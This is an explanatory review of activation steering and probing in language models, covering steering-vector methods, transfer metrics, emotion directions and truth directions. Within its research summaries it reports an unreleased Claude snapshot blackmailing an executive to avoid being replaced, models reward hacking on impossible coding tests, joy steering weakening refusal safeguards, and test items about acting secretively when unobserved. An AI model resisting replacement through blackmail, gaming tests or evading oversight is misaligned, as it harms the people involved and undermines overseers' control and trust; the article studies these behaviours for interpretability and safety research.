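# Steering emotion and belief in language models, and why one steering vector often fails on new items

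## Directions, probes and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing its prompt. As the model processes a text, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its internal state, which shifts the output, for instance towards a gloomier tone or towards agreement with the user. Probing, an older method, only reads the internal state. The researcher trains a simple classifier to recover an attribute such as sentiment or truthfulness from that state. Both methods rely on the assumption that the model represents such an attribute along a line in the space of its internal states, so that a researcher can both measure the position along the line and shift it.

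The same steering vector may push the answer to one question in the intended direction, leave another unchanged and push a third the opposite way. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that emotions, traits and beliefs have no single direction that works for every question. Others suspect that the usual method of computing the vector also captures something other than the intended attribute. This disagreement is hard to follow or settle without a precise account of what these vectors are and how researchers measure their effects.

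### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which most steering experiments modify. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation and a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

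The idea that directions in this space carry meaning predates current models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that roughly the same offset led from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" as from "man" to "woman". Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its present form in 2022 with the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that in this form it is hardly a hypothesis. The claim that models represent every feature linearly is false, since GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the weaker claim that they represent some features linearly cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

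They recommend limiting each claim to one model, one layer, one precisely defined feature and one set of test data. The choice of feature and test data can change the result considerably. A linear probe on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello told white discs from black ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the feature was redefined as "my disc" against "your disc". Word vectors that solved 75 per cent of one set of analogies solved fewer than 30 per cent of a larger set. A direction found on one set of items (single test cases, such as questions or statements) may therefore be missing on another.

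"Linear" can also refer to several different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three. The subspace claim is that the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, all lie along a common line. The measurement claim is that a linear function of the activation gives the probability that the attribute is present, up to the usual logistic transformation. The intervention claim, which is the one that matters for steering, is that adding a suitable vector changes the attribute and leaves other attributes alone. Park and colleagues prove that the three agree under stated conditions. In particular, if an attribute has such a vector, adding more of it steadily raises the probability of the target value, while the probabilities for attributes that can vary independently of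 it stay constant.

These theorems concern the final layer, just before the model computes its logits. Researchers usually steer near the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure there, and that nobody has yet explained why. The proofs therefore show that reading and steering directions can coincide, but don't guarantee that they do at layer 13.

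### Reading an attribute and causing it

A linear probe assigns each activation a a score

score(a) = w · a + b

where w is a vector of weights, b a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples and checks the probe on others. High accuracy shows that the information is available in linear form at that layer. It does not show that the model does anything with it, a limitation that *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) already made explicit. A probe will also take whatever correlates with its target. Park and colleagues give the case of French text that happens to be mostly about men: a probe for French trained on it may come to measure, in part, the sex of the person described.

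Lee and colleagues call these two matters the formation of a representation and its use. Probes bear on formation. Evidence about use needs an intervention, and steering is the simplest one. The researcher replaces the activation a with

a′ = a + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ, the multiplier, sets the strength and the sign. A line of algebra shows why a probe cannot stand in for a behavioural test here. After steering, the probe's score is w · a + b + λ(w · v), which is the old score plus λ(w · v). The added term does not contain a. Whatever the item, the probe's reading moves by exactly the same amount, and if v and w point the same way that amount is positive by construction. The model's answer depends on what the remaining layers make of the altered activation, and that can differ from item to item. Whether a direction that reads an attribute well also steers it well is therefore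 an empirical question, with mixed results so far.

### Contrastive activation addition

Most later studies either use or criticise one method of computing v, contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues had earlier worked with a single pair of prompts in GPT-2-XL, subtracting the activations of one from those of the other, but the result was not robust to changes of prompt. CAA uses hundreds of pairs instead.

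The pairs come from two-option questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the recipe on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. A typical item asks the model whether it would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and offers (A) for No and (B) for Yes. The attribute is the belief that no human is watching, so B is the positive answer. The researcher makes two prompts that are identical except that one ends with B and the other with A. The researcher then runs the model on both and records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. Subtracting the A activation from the B activation removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a vector that reflects answering B rather than A.

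A single difference of this kind also contains the plain difference between the letters A and B. Tan and colleagues therefore randomise which letter marks the positive answer, so that the letters roughly cancel over the dataset. The steering vector is the average over all N items:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

with xᵢ the question, yᵢ⁺ the positive answer and yᵢ⁻ the negative one. Since every item supplies one activation of each sort, this equals the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, hence the name difference of means. The average settles down quickly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found in Llama2-7B-Chat that vectors from different random draws of 200 to 500 training items were almost identical in direction, whereas draws of 5 to 30 gave widely different ones. Sampling noise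 in a vector from a large dataset can hardly explain, then, why the vector succeeds on one item and fails on another. (A stable average may of course still be an average of the wrong thing.)

Researchers choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector at every layer, applied it with multipliers of −1 and 1, and compared the effects on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Projections of the activations were consistent with this, as positive and negative answers began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the clusters appeared suddenly at layer 10. Tan and colleagues chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They then repeated the search on the datasets where steering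 had worked worst. The best layer was nearly always the same, so it is unlikely that those failures came simply from steering at the wrong layer.

In practice, the multiplier can only be raised so far before the text degrades. Studies also add the vector at different positions, which matters when comparing their results. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token.

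In the 13B chat model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, in which the model consents to having its goals changed, from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, and it fell whether the sycophancy vector was subtracted (to 0.56) or added (to 0.60).

### Measuring the effect

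Probabilities squeeze large changes near 0 and 1, so Tan and colleagues score an item by the difference between two logits:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A positive m means that the model favours the answer showing the attribute. They expect this score to follow the activations more nearly in a straight line than a probability would. For each item they compute m at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a line. The slope of the line is the steerability:

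s = Σⱼ (λⱼ − λ̄)(mⱼ − m̄) / Σⱼ (λⱼ − λ̄)²

where bars denote averages. With these multipliers λ̄ is zero and the denominator is 7, so s reduces to one seventh of the sum of λⱼmⱼ. A steerability of 2 means that raising the multiplier by one adds about 2 to the logit difference. An item with a negative slope is anti-steerable: the vector moves the answer away from the intended one. For a whole dataset Tan and colleagues fit the line to the mean scores, which comes to the same thing as averaging the slopes of the items. Braun and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the score with steering at λ = 1 minus the score without it, and count an item as anti-steerable when that is below zero. The two measures agree where the response is a straight line and may disagree where it bends.

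To compare a vector from one setting with a vector made for another, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability. Let v(A) come from dataset A and v(B) from dataset B, and test both on B:

relative steerability = s(v(A), B) / s(v(B), B)

If B's own vector has a steerability of 0.8 on B and A's vector has 0.6, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that A's vector works as well on B as B's own, and a negative ratio means that one of the two vectors steers in the wrong direction. Doubling a vector's length doubles its effect wherever the response is linear, so Tan and colleagues rescale the vectors to equal length to make the comparison fair. The ratio also becomes erratic when the denominator is small, so they leave out cases where the baseline steerability is under 0.25. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly cautions that some apparently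 poor transfer may only mean that there was little effect to transfer.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries, the difference of means is v = (1, 0.5), and we steer three items. Each item has a sensitivity vector g, such that a small change d in the activation changes the logit difference by g · d. The later layers and the rest of the prompt determine g, and the calculation of v does not use g. Steering with λ = 1 then changes the logit difference by g · v.

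| Item | Sensitivity g | Effect g · v | Cosine of g and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 + 0.25 = −0.75 | −0.60 |

The average effect is 1.25 divided by 3, or about 0.42, so a researcher who reported only that number would record a success even though item 3 moves the wrong way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own task-level averages. Such items are not rare, since Braun and colleagues found that about a third of all items were anti-steerable. A probe with weights equal to v would also miss the failure, because its reading rises by v · v = 1.25 on every item, including item 3.

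The vector is at fault in this example. Steering with (0.2, 1) instead gives effects of 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, all in the intended direction, so a shared direction existed and the difference of means missed it. If the third item's sensitivity were (−1, 0), the original vector would have an effect of −1 on that item, which looks like the same sort of failure. But no other vector could work on all three items, because any vector that raises item 1 lowers item 3 by the same amount. The effects of a single vector do not distinguish these two situations, and much of the dispute over steering is about which one applies.

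The last column of the table holds the cosine similarity, the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors have cosines very close to 0. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0 ± 0.02 for random directions in Gemma-3 12B, a Google model, so a cosine of 0.5 there is a strong resemblance. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths. Items 1 and 2 have different cosines but equal effects because item 2's sensitivity vector is longer.

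Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a steering vector is a displacement of the activation, while a probe's weights are a rule for reading it, and that the two behave differently when the coordinates change. If the second axis of the example is stretched by a factor of four, the steering vector becomes (1, 2). The sensitivity of item 1, which is a reading rule, stays at (1, 0), and its product with the steering vector is still 1, as it must be for the model to behave as before. But the cosine between them drops from 0.89 to 0.45. Using cosine similarity therefore assumes that the given coordinates have the right geometry. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine this geometry for the final layer, because the model's probabilities are the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the output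 vectors change to match. Cosines can still be useful, but a low cosine between a probe and a steering vector is, on its own, poor evidence that they concern different attributes.

### Three kinds of transfer

We learn very little when a steering vector works on the items used to create it, so the interesting results all concern transfer, meaning the vector's effect beyond those items. Some tests of transfer are much stricter than others.

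The easiest test of a steering vector uses new items from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues typically have 1,000 items per attribute, and use 40 per cent to compute the vector, 10 per cent to choose settings and 50 per cent for testing. The topic, format and wording stay the same, so if the vector fails on individual test items, a change of subject or task cannot be the reason.

A harder test changes the topic or the wording. For example, a researcher might compute a truth direction from statements about cities and test it on statements about arithmetic. Tan and colleagues instead change the text around the question. For the dataset on being watched, they insert "You believe you are being watched by humans", or its opposite, either in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or before the user's question. They then apply a vector computed on one version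 to another. Relative steerability was designed for this comparison.

Transfer to a new task changes what the model has to produce. CAA vectors are derived from one-letter answers, so applying them to free text is already a transfer. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4 rating the text. The corrigibility vector raised the average rating from 2.82 to 4.70. For refusal, the average stayed at 4.62 when the vector was added and fell only to 4.60 when it was subtracted. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that the strength of style and trait vectors changed considerably when they were applied to summarising and email writing, and that more traits weakened in summaries than in emails.

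Some steering vectors transfer almost perfectly to a new task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors computed from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mathematics problems of MGSM from 73.64 to 77.04. This was slightly better than the 76.53 reached with vectors computed from MGSM itself. The ratio of the two gains, which is analogous to relative steerability, is about 1.18. The language of a text may be easier to steer than a personality trait, and average accuracy does not show how many individual answers got worse.

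These tests also differ in what they imply about linear representation. Tan and colleagues argue that success near the original data is evidence only of local linearity, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, is that each attribute has a single direction across all of activation space, and only transfer to more distant data tests this. Controlling a model requires less. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) requires only that adding a vector at some places in the network has predictable effects, whether or not the linearity is perfect. However, an average over a dataset doesn't show which items the effects are predictable on.

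## Evidence for shared emotion and personality directions

Studies of emotion provide the best evidence so far that one direction can work across many contexts. Several groups have built a vector from one kind of text and found that it detects the same emotion in very different texts, and that adding it changes what the model writes or chooses. The most extensive study is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size.

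There is reason to expect emotion directions in a language model because it learns to predict human writing. People write differently when they are angry, frightened or content, so representing a character's emotion helps the model predict the text. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and the same representations may shape its behaviour in that role. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

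### Building and checking the emotion vectors

The team began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion e gives μ(e), and the first version of the vector is

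v(e) = μ(e) − μ̄

where μ̄ is the mean over all the emotions. This is a difference of means in which the other 170 emotions supply the negative examples. Since every emotion has stories on the same topics, the subject matter should largely cancel.

Some variation that had nothing to do with emotion still affected the readings. To remove it, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, the directions along which these activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half of the variance. With u₁ to u_K as these directions, each of length one, the final vector is

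v′(e) = v(e) − Σₖ (uₖ · v(e)) uₖ

which is at right angles to every direction removed. The main findings also hold without this step, and vectors computed from dialogues instead of stories gave similar results. The choice of recipe therefore seems to matter less here than one might fear.

The team used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of the analysis. They first ran the vectors over a large collection of web documents and conversations, and each vector activated most strongly on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also multiplied each vector by the model's output vectors to see which tokens' logits it raised. The "desperate" vector raised the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely".

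Vectors that only detected emotional words would pass both of these checks, so the more informative tests used prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one prompt, the user had forgotten his mother's birthday. In another, the user had received an eviction notice after 18 months without work. The vectors for the expected emotions responded. A stricter test kept the wording almost constant and changed only a number. The user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is life-threatening at the higher dose. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose.

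The same vectors also track the emotions of different speakers, mostly reflecting the user's emotion on the user's words and the assistant's on the assistant's words. In eight conversations where the two speakers' emotions should differ, readings during the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the last token before the reply, and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand and do not keep a lasting record of one character's state. This supports a shared direction in one respect, since the direction for fear does not depend on who is afraid.

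The arrangement of the vectors resembles the arrangement of emotions that psychologists find in people. For the 45 emotions with available human ratings, the main axis of variation among the 171 vectors correlates at 0.81 with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). Sofroniew and colleagues attach little importance to this because they expect a simple model of word meanings, applied to the same stories, to show much the same structure.

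### Effects on preferences, cheating and blackmail

To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, the team listed 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people of their savings. The model chose between the two activities in each of 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583. Probe readings on the activities correlated with these scores, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

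The researchers then divided the activities into two equal groups and steered the middle layers only on the tokens of one group, using a vector half as long as the average activation. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that gains 212 points over an equal rival wins about 77 per cent of their comparisons, and one that loses 303 points wins about 15 per cent. The team tested 35 emotion vectors in this way. The more strongly an emotion's reading had correlated with preference, the more steering with it shifted preference (r = 0.85).

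However, each of these Elo changes is an average over 32 activities, so some activities may have lost Elo even where the mean rose. For example, the mean gain would also be 212 if 24 activities gained 400 and the other eight lost 352. The correlation of 0.85 cannot rule this out, because it compares emotion vectors, not activities.

The behavioural tests are further removed from the stories. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a scenario where the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios (the released model rarely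 does so). Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the steered rates as 72 per cent and zero respectively, but these figures are second-hand, and the paper also misdescribes how Anthropic obtained its vectors.

Other emotions had less consistent effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage. A single slope such as steerability would describe this result poorly because the effect changes direction as steering gets stronger. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail.

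In a second set of tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method allows. It could still pass by exploiting a quirk in the tests, which is known as reward hacking. The "desperate" vector again increased cheating, and the "calm" vector reduced it. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model's reasoning was full of outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed methodical and contained no emotional language. This is evidence against the view that the vector merely makes emotional words more likely and the model then acts in keeping with the words it has written.

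This result is impressive by the standards of transfer set out earlier, because vectors from short stories about fictional characters changed how often the model cheated at programming. But the blackmail rate, like the Elo changes, is an average, so the "desperate" vector may have had the opposite effect in some scenarios.

### Other models, sources and languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether emotions occupy the same directions in texts from different sources. They found the main directions along which activations varied for artificial sentences, each rewritten to express several emotions. For each emotion, they then compared the mean activation for these sentences with the mean in each of eight datasets of human writing, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories, French texts for children, and German plays of the eighteenth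 and nineteenth centuries. Across versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, and it was about as high for other languages as for English.

Classifying single sentences was much harder. When the human-written texts were projected into the space found with the artificial ones, linear probes identified the emotion correctly in only 39 to 47 per cent of cases, which Reichman and colleagues correctly describe as above chance. The two results can differ this much because a mean over hundreds of sentences can point in a stable direction while the individual sentences scatter widely around it. High cosines between means are also weaker evidence than they seem, because activations often share a large component whatever the text is about. Jeong measured the average cosine between emotionally neutral sentences and obtained 0.69 in the instruction-tuned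 Llama-3.2 3B and 0.99 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B. Unless a researcher first subtracts the common component, a cosine of 0.9 may be only weak evidence of a shared emotion direction.

Reichman and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B, which raised the share of texts for which the model named the target emotion from 9 to 83 per cent in English and from 8 to 84 per cent in other languages. For each emotion, they trained a small neural network that takes the current activation, projected into the emotion space, and computes a shift from it. Unlike a fixed vector, this shift can differ from text to text. The experiment supports a shared subspace, a small set of directions that carries emotion in all these texts, but it does not show whether one vector per emotion would have been enough. Reichman and colleagues leave images and speech to future work.

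In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with a fixed vector. They trained a linear probe to tell joy from anger in Reddit comments and used the probe's weights, scaled to length one, as the steering vector in three layers. The prompt was always "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 for emotional tone and for coherence, without knowing which vector had produced each sentence.

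| Target | Emotional tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence (10 = natural prose) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The difference in tone is very large, and no rater gave any sentence in the anger group a tone above 3. But the anger vector hardly produced angry sentences. When Choi and Weber steered directly from joy to anger, only 46 per cent of the words were recognisable English, and about 40 per cent of those were expletives. Joy and anger lie at opposite ends of the same line in this experiment, so steering along it produced fluent text towards joy and near-gibberish towards anger. The joy result is also hard to interpret because the raters saw no unsteered sentences, and an ordinary reply to such a prompt might score above 5. The experiment used only one prompt, so it cannot show whether the effect depends on the prompt.

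Choi and Weber suspect that curvature explains the collapse. They found that emotions form a rough V in the Llama model, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with neutral text at the point and increasingly intense positive and negative emotions along the two arms. A straight push from joy to anger may land in a region that ordinary text never reaches. They tried to avoid this by combining two vectors, one towards neutral and one from neutral to the target. The share of recognisable words in the anger group rose from 46 to 53 per cent, but coherence barely changed (2.40 against 2.47). This is a weak test of the idea, because if both vectors are added at the same layer, their sum is just another fixed vector and the activation never passes through the neutral region. Choi and Weber also regard the curvature as modest and a linear description as a good approximation.

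Jeong compared two ways of extracting emotion vectors from small models. In one, the model writes a story about an emotion and the researcher records activations halfway through; in the other, the model reads a prepared passage. Across 20 emotions, the model's own stories gave better-separated vectors in all seven models where both methods applied. The comparison is not quite fair, because it used ten stories per emotion but only three passages, and recorded activations at different positions.

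No model in the comparison gave opposite emotions a negative cosine. In SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of 0.32. Jeong infers that Anthropic's method does not carry over to small models, perhaps because they lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence. A simpler explanation is available. Jeong subtracted the mean activation on neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions. Suppose that emotional text of any kind shifts the activation by c relative to neutral text, and that happiness adds a further d while sadness subtracts it, with c and d at right angles. Subtracting the neutral mean leaves c + d and c − d, whose cosine is

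(|c|² − |d|²) / (|c|² + |d|²)

This cosine is positive whenever c is longer than d, and it equals 0.32 when c is 1.4 times as long as d. Subtracting the mean of the two emotions leaves d and −d, which have a cosine of −1. The same model can therefore give a positive or negative cosine, depending on the baseline. The vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues add up to zero by construction, so some pairs among them had to have negative cosines.

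Jeong's steering results are more favourable to shared directions. Across nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, an independent emotion classifier confirmed the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases. This is one of the few results on emotion that counts individual cases. The failure rate is far lower than that of Braun and colleagues, who found a third of items to be anti-steerable, but Jeong's cases repeat a handful of scenarios across models, and the intended changes are coarse, such as from sad to happy. Text quality also varied greatly. At the highest strength, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B still wrote coherently, but Gemma-3 1B repeated single words. For the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, rose from 15 to 1,870.

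### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can also instruct a model to be cheerful. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) introduced PsySET, a benchmark that compares instructions, steering vectors and fine-tuning on emotions and personality traits. They tested four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and report their main results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In one set of emotion tasks, the model writes free text, such as an invented memory or the continuation of an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o judges which emotion the text expresses. In another task, the model picks its current emotion from a list. The table shows some of their results.

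| Method | Free text with target emotion (%) | Target emotion picked from list (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 77.5 | 100.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3 | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| Difference of means, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Probe vector, all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Probe vector, all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |

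Prompting with examples works best overall. A steering vector can outperform it on free text, but only at a strength that ruins the prose. Vectors allow finer control, since the expressed emotion grows steadily with the multiplier, while adding "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt makes little difference to how often the emotion comes across.

The fourth row of the table is more relevant to the question of shared directions. At the same strength, one vector produced the right emotion in nearly three-quarters of the free texts but almost never led the model to pick that emotion from a list. Testing the vector on only one of these tasks would therefore have been misleading. Vectors added to just two middle layers did well on both tasks, so the results don't have to differ between tasks. But those vectors also came from a different dataset, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of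 the improvement is due to the layers.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) is more favourable to steering than PsySET, which Blas and Ferrara also worked on. In 11 of 14 models, vectors computed as a difference of means outperformed Personality Prompting, an established method of inducing traits with instructions, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in 13 of the 14 models.

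The two studies measured different things. Blas and colleagues worked on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the methods on free text, where vectors tend to do well. PsySET tested emotions as well as traits and included multiple-choice tasks, where prompts score almost perfectly. The prompts used for comparison also differed, since PsySET compared vectors with several styles of prompt, including prompts with examples. Blas and colleagues searched for the best steering strength without an upper limit, stopping only where fluency suffered, and measured strength in units calibrated to the trait. Searching only a fixed range can miss the best setting and make steering look weaker than it is.

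The two studies largely agree where they overlap. For extraversion, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that vectors in a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on measures of both writing style and answers to everyday situations. A carefully tuned vector can therefore compete with a good prompt at giving free text a personality, but nobody has shown that it can do so across emotions and question formats. Neither study's ranking of vectors against prompts settles whether traits have shared directions. A vector could work equally well on every item and still lose to a better prompt, or it could win on average while shifting a minority of items the wrong way. Blas and colleagues' finding that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the vector's strength is more relevant, though it also describes overall scores.

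PsySET also shows that an emotion vector can change much more than emotion. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards joy made the model easier to persuade to answer forbidden requests and worsened its scores on stereotypes. Steering towards anger made its language more toxic but made it less likely to leak private information. Under the strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, a joy vector should not change unrelated attributes. However, prompts that asked for joy also weakened the safeguards, so the vector may not be the cause. The model may represent cheerful characters as more obliging, in which case even an accurate joy vector would have this side effect.

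### Ratings by human readers

Most of these results depend on a classifier or another language model to judge the text. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, instead collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers. The researchers steered a variant of Llama-3-8B without the usual safety training. For each of six emotions, they took the mean activation on Reddit comments with that emotion, subtracted the mean for the other categories, and added the result in every layer at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated how intense the emotion was and how easy the text was to understand.

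A steering strength of about 0.15 reliably made the target emotion more noticeable and kept the text comprehensible. The size of the effect varied greatly between emotions. Diallo and colleagues report it as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that steering strength accounts for after setting aside other factors. It was 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise.

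A shortage of examples cannot explain the weak result for surprise. The dataset has 5,839 comments for surprise, while the two strongest vectors, for disgust and fear, came from the two smallest samples, with 881 and 814 comments. Surprise may be a less uniform category, since people can be surprised by good or bad news, and averaging over both would lose most of what is specific to each. This is a guess, but it would fit the large role of valence in the other studies.

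The effect sizes also pool answers to 19 prompts, each rated by ten people, so the surprise vector may have had opposite effects on different prompts, which largely cancelled out.

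## Evidence for shared truth and belief directions

Research on language models uses "belief" in three senses, and a direction for one is not necessarily a direction for another. The first is the model's own verdict on whether a sentence, such as "The cup is blue", is true or false. The second is an attributed belief. In a story where Anna thinks that a red cup is blue, the model may also keep track of what Anna thinks, which can conflict with its own verdict. The third sense comes from Bayesian statistics and is the probability the model assigns to a latent concept, an unstated explanation of the text, such as that the speaker is a cynic. None of these senses requires a model to hold convictions as a person does.

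Most of this work studies whether a model judges statements to be true, and it has a difficulty that work on emotion does not. Researchers label the statements by whether they are true, not by how the model judges them, so a truth probe measures the model's judgment only if the model mostly knows the relevant facts.

### Truth directions across topics and tasks

By 2023, several groups had trained linear probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, at least on data like their training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that such a probe may capture little about truth in general. They trained one on LLaMA2-7b-chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe classified 82 per cent of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54 per cent of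 items from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50.

The researchers addressed this by training on more varied data. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 14 of the tasks, and tested them on the other three (summarising, answering questions from memory and completing a passage). Accuracy on the unseen tasks was 69 per cent for logistic regression and 70 per cent for a difference of means, compared with 65 per cent when they asked the model whether each answer was correct. Adding tasks improved accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference of means reached 77 per cent in Mistral-7B and 74 per cent in LLaMA2-13b-chat, although asking LLaMA2-13b-chat directly worked almost as well.

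Liu and colleagues read this as support for a universal hyperplane, the flat boundary where the probe's score is zero. The truth direction is at right angles to this boundary. An accuracy of 70 per cent is modest support. The accuracy of logistic regression rose to 79 per cent when the training data also included examples from the test datasets, so some of what separates right from wrong answers seems to be specific to each dataset. Their probe also combines the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from several layers. Unlike most steering vectors, the direction it finds therefore does not lie in the residual stream of a single layer.

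Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used much simpler material and could explain one failure precisely. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that a probe trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", broke down on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues collected statements on six topics, together with their negations, and recorded activations at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They approximated the activation for statement j on topic i by

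â = μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μᵢ is the mean activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

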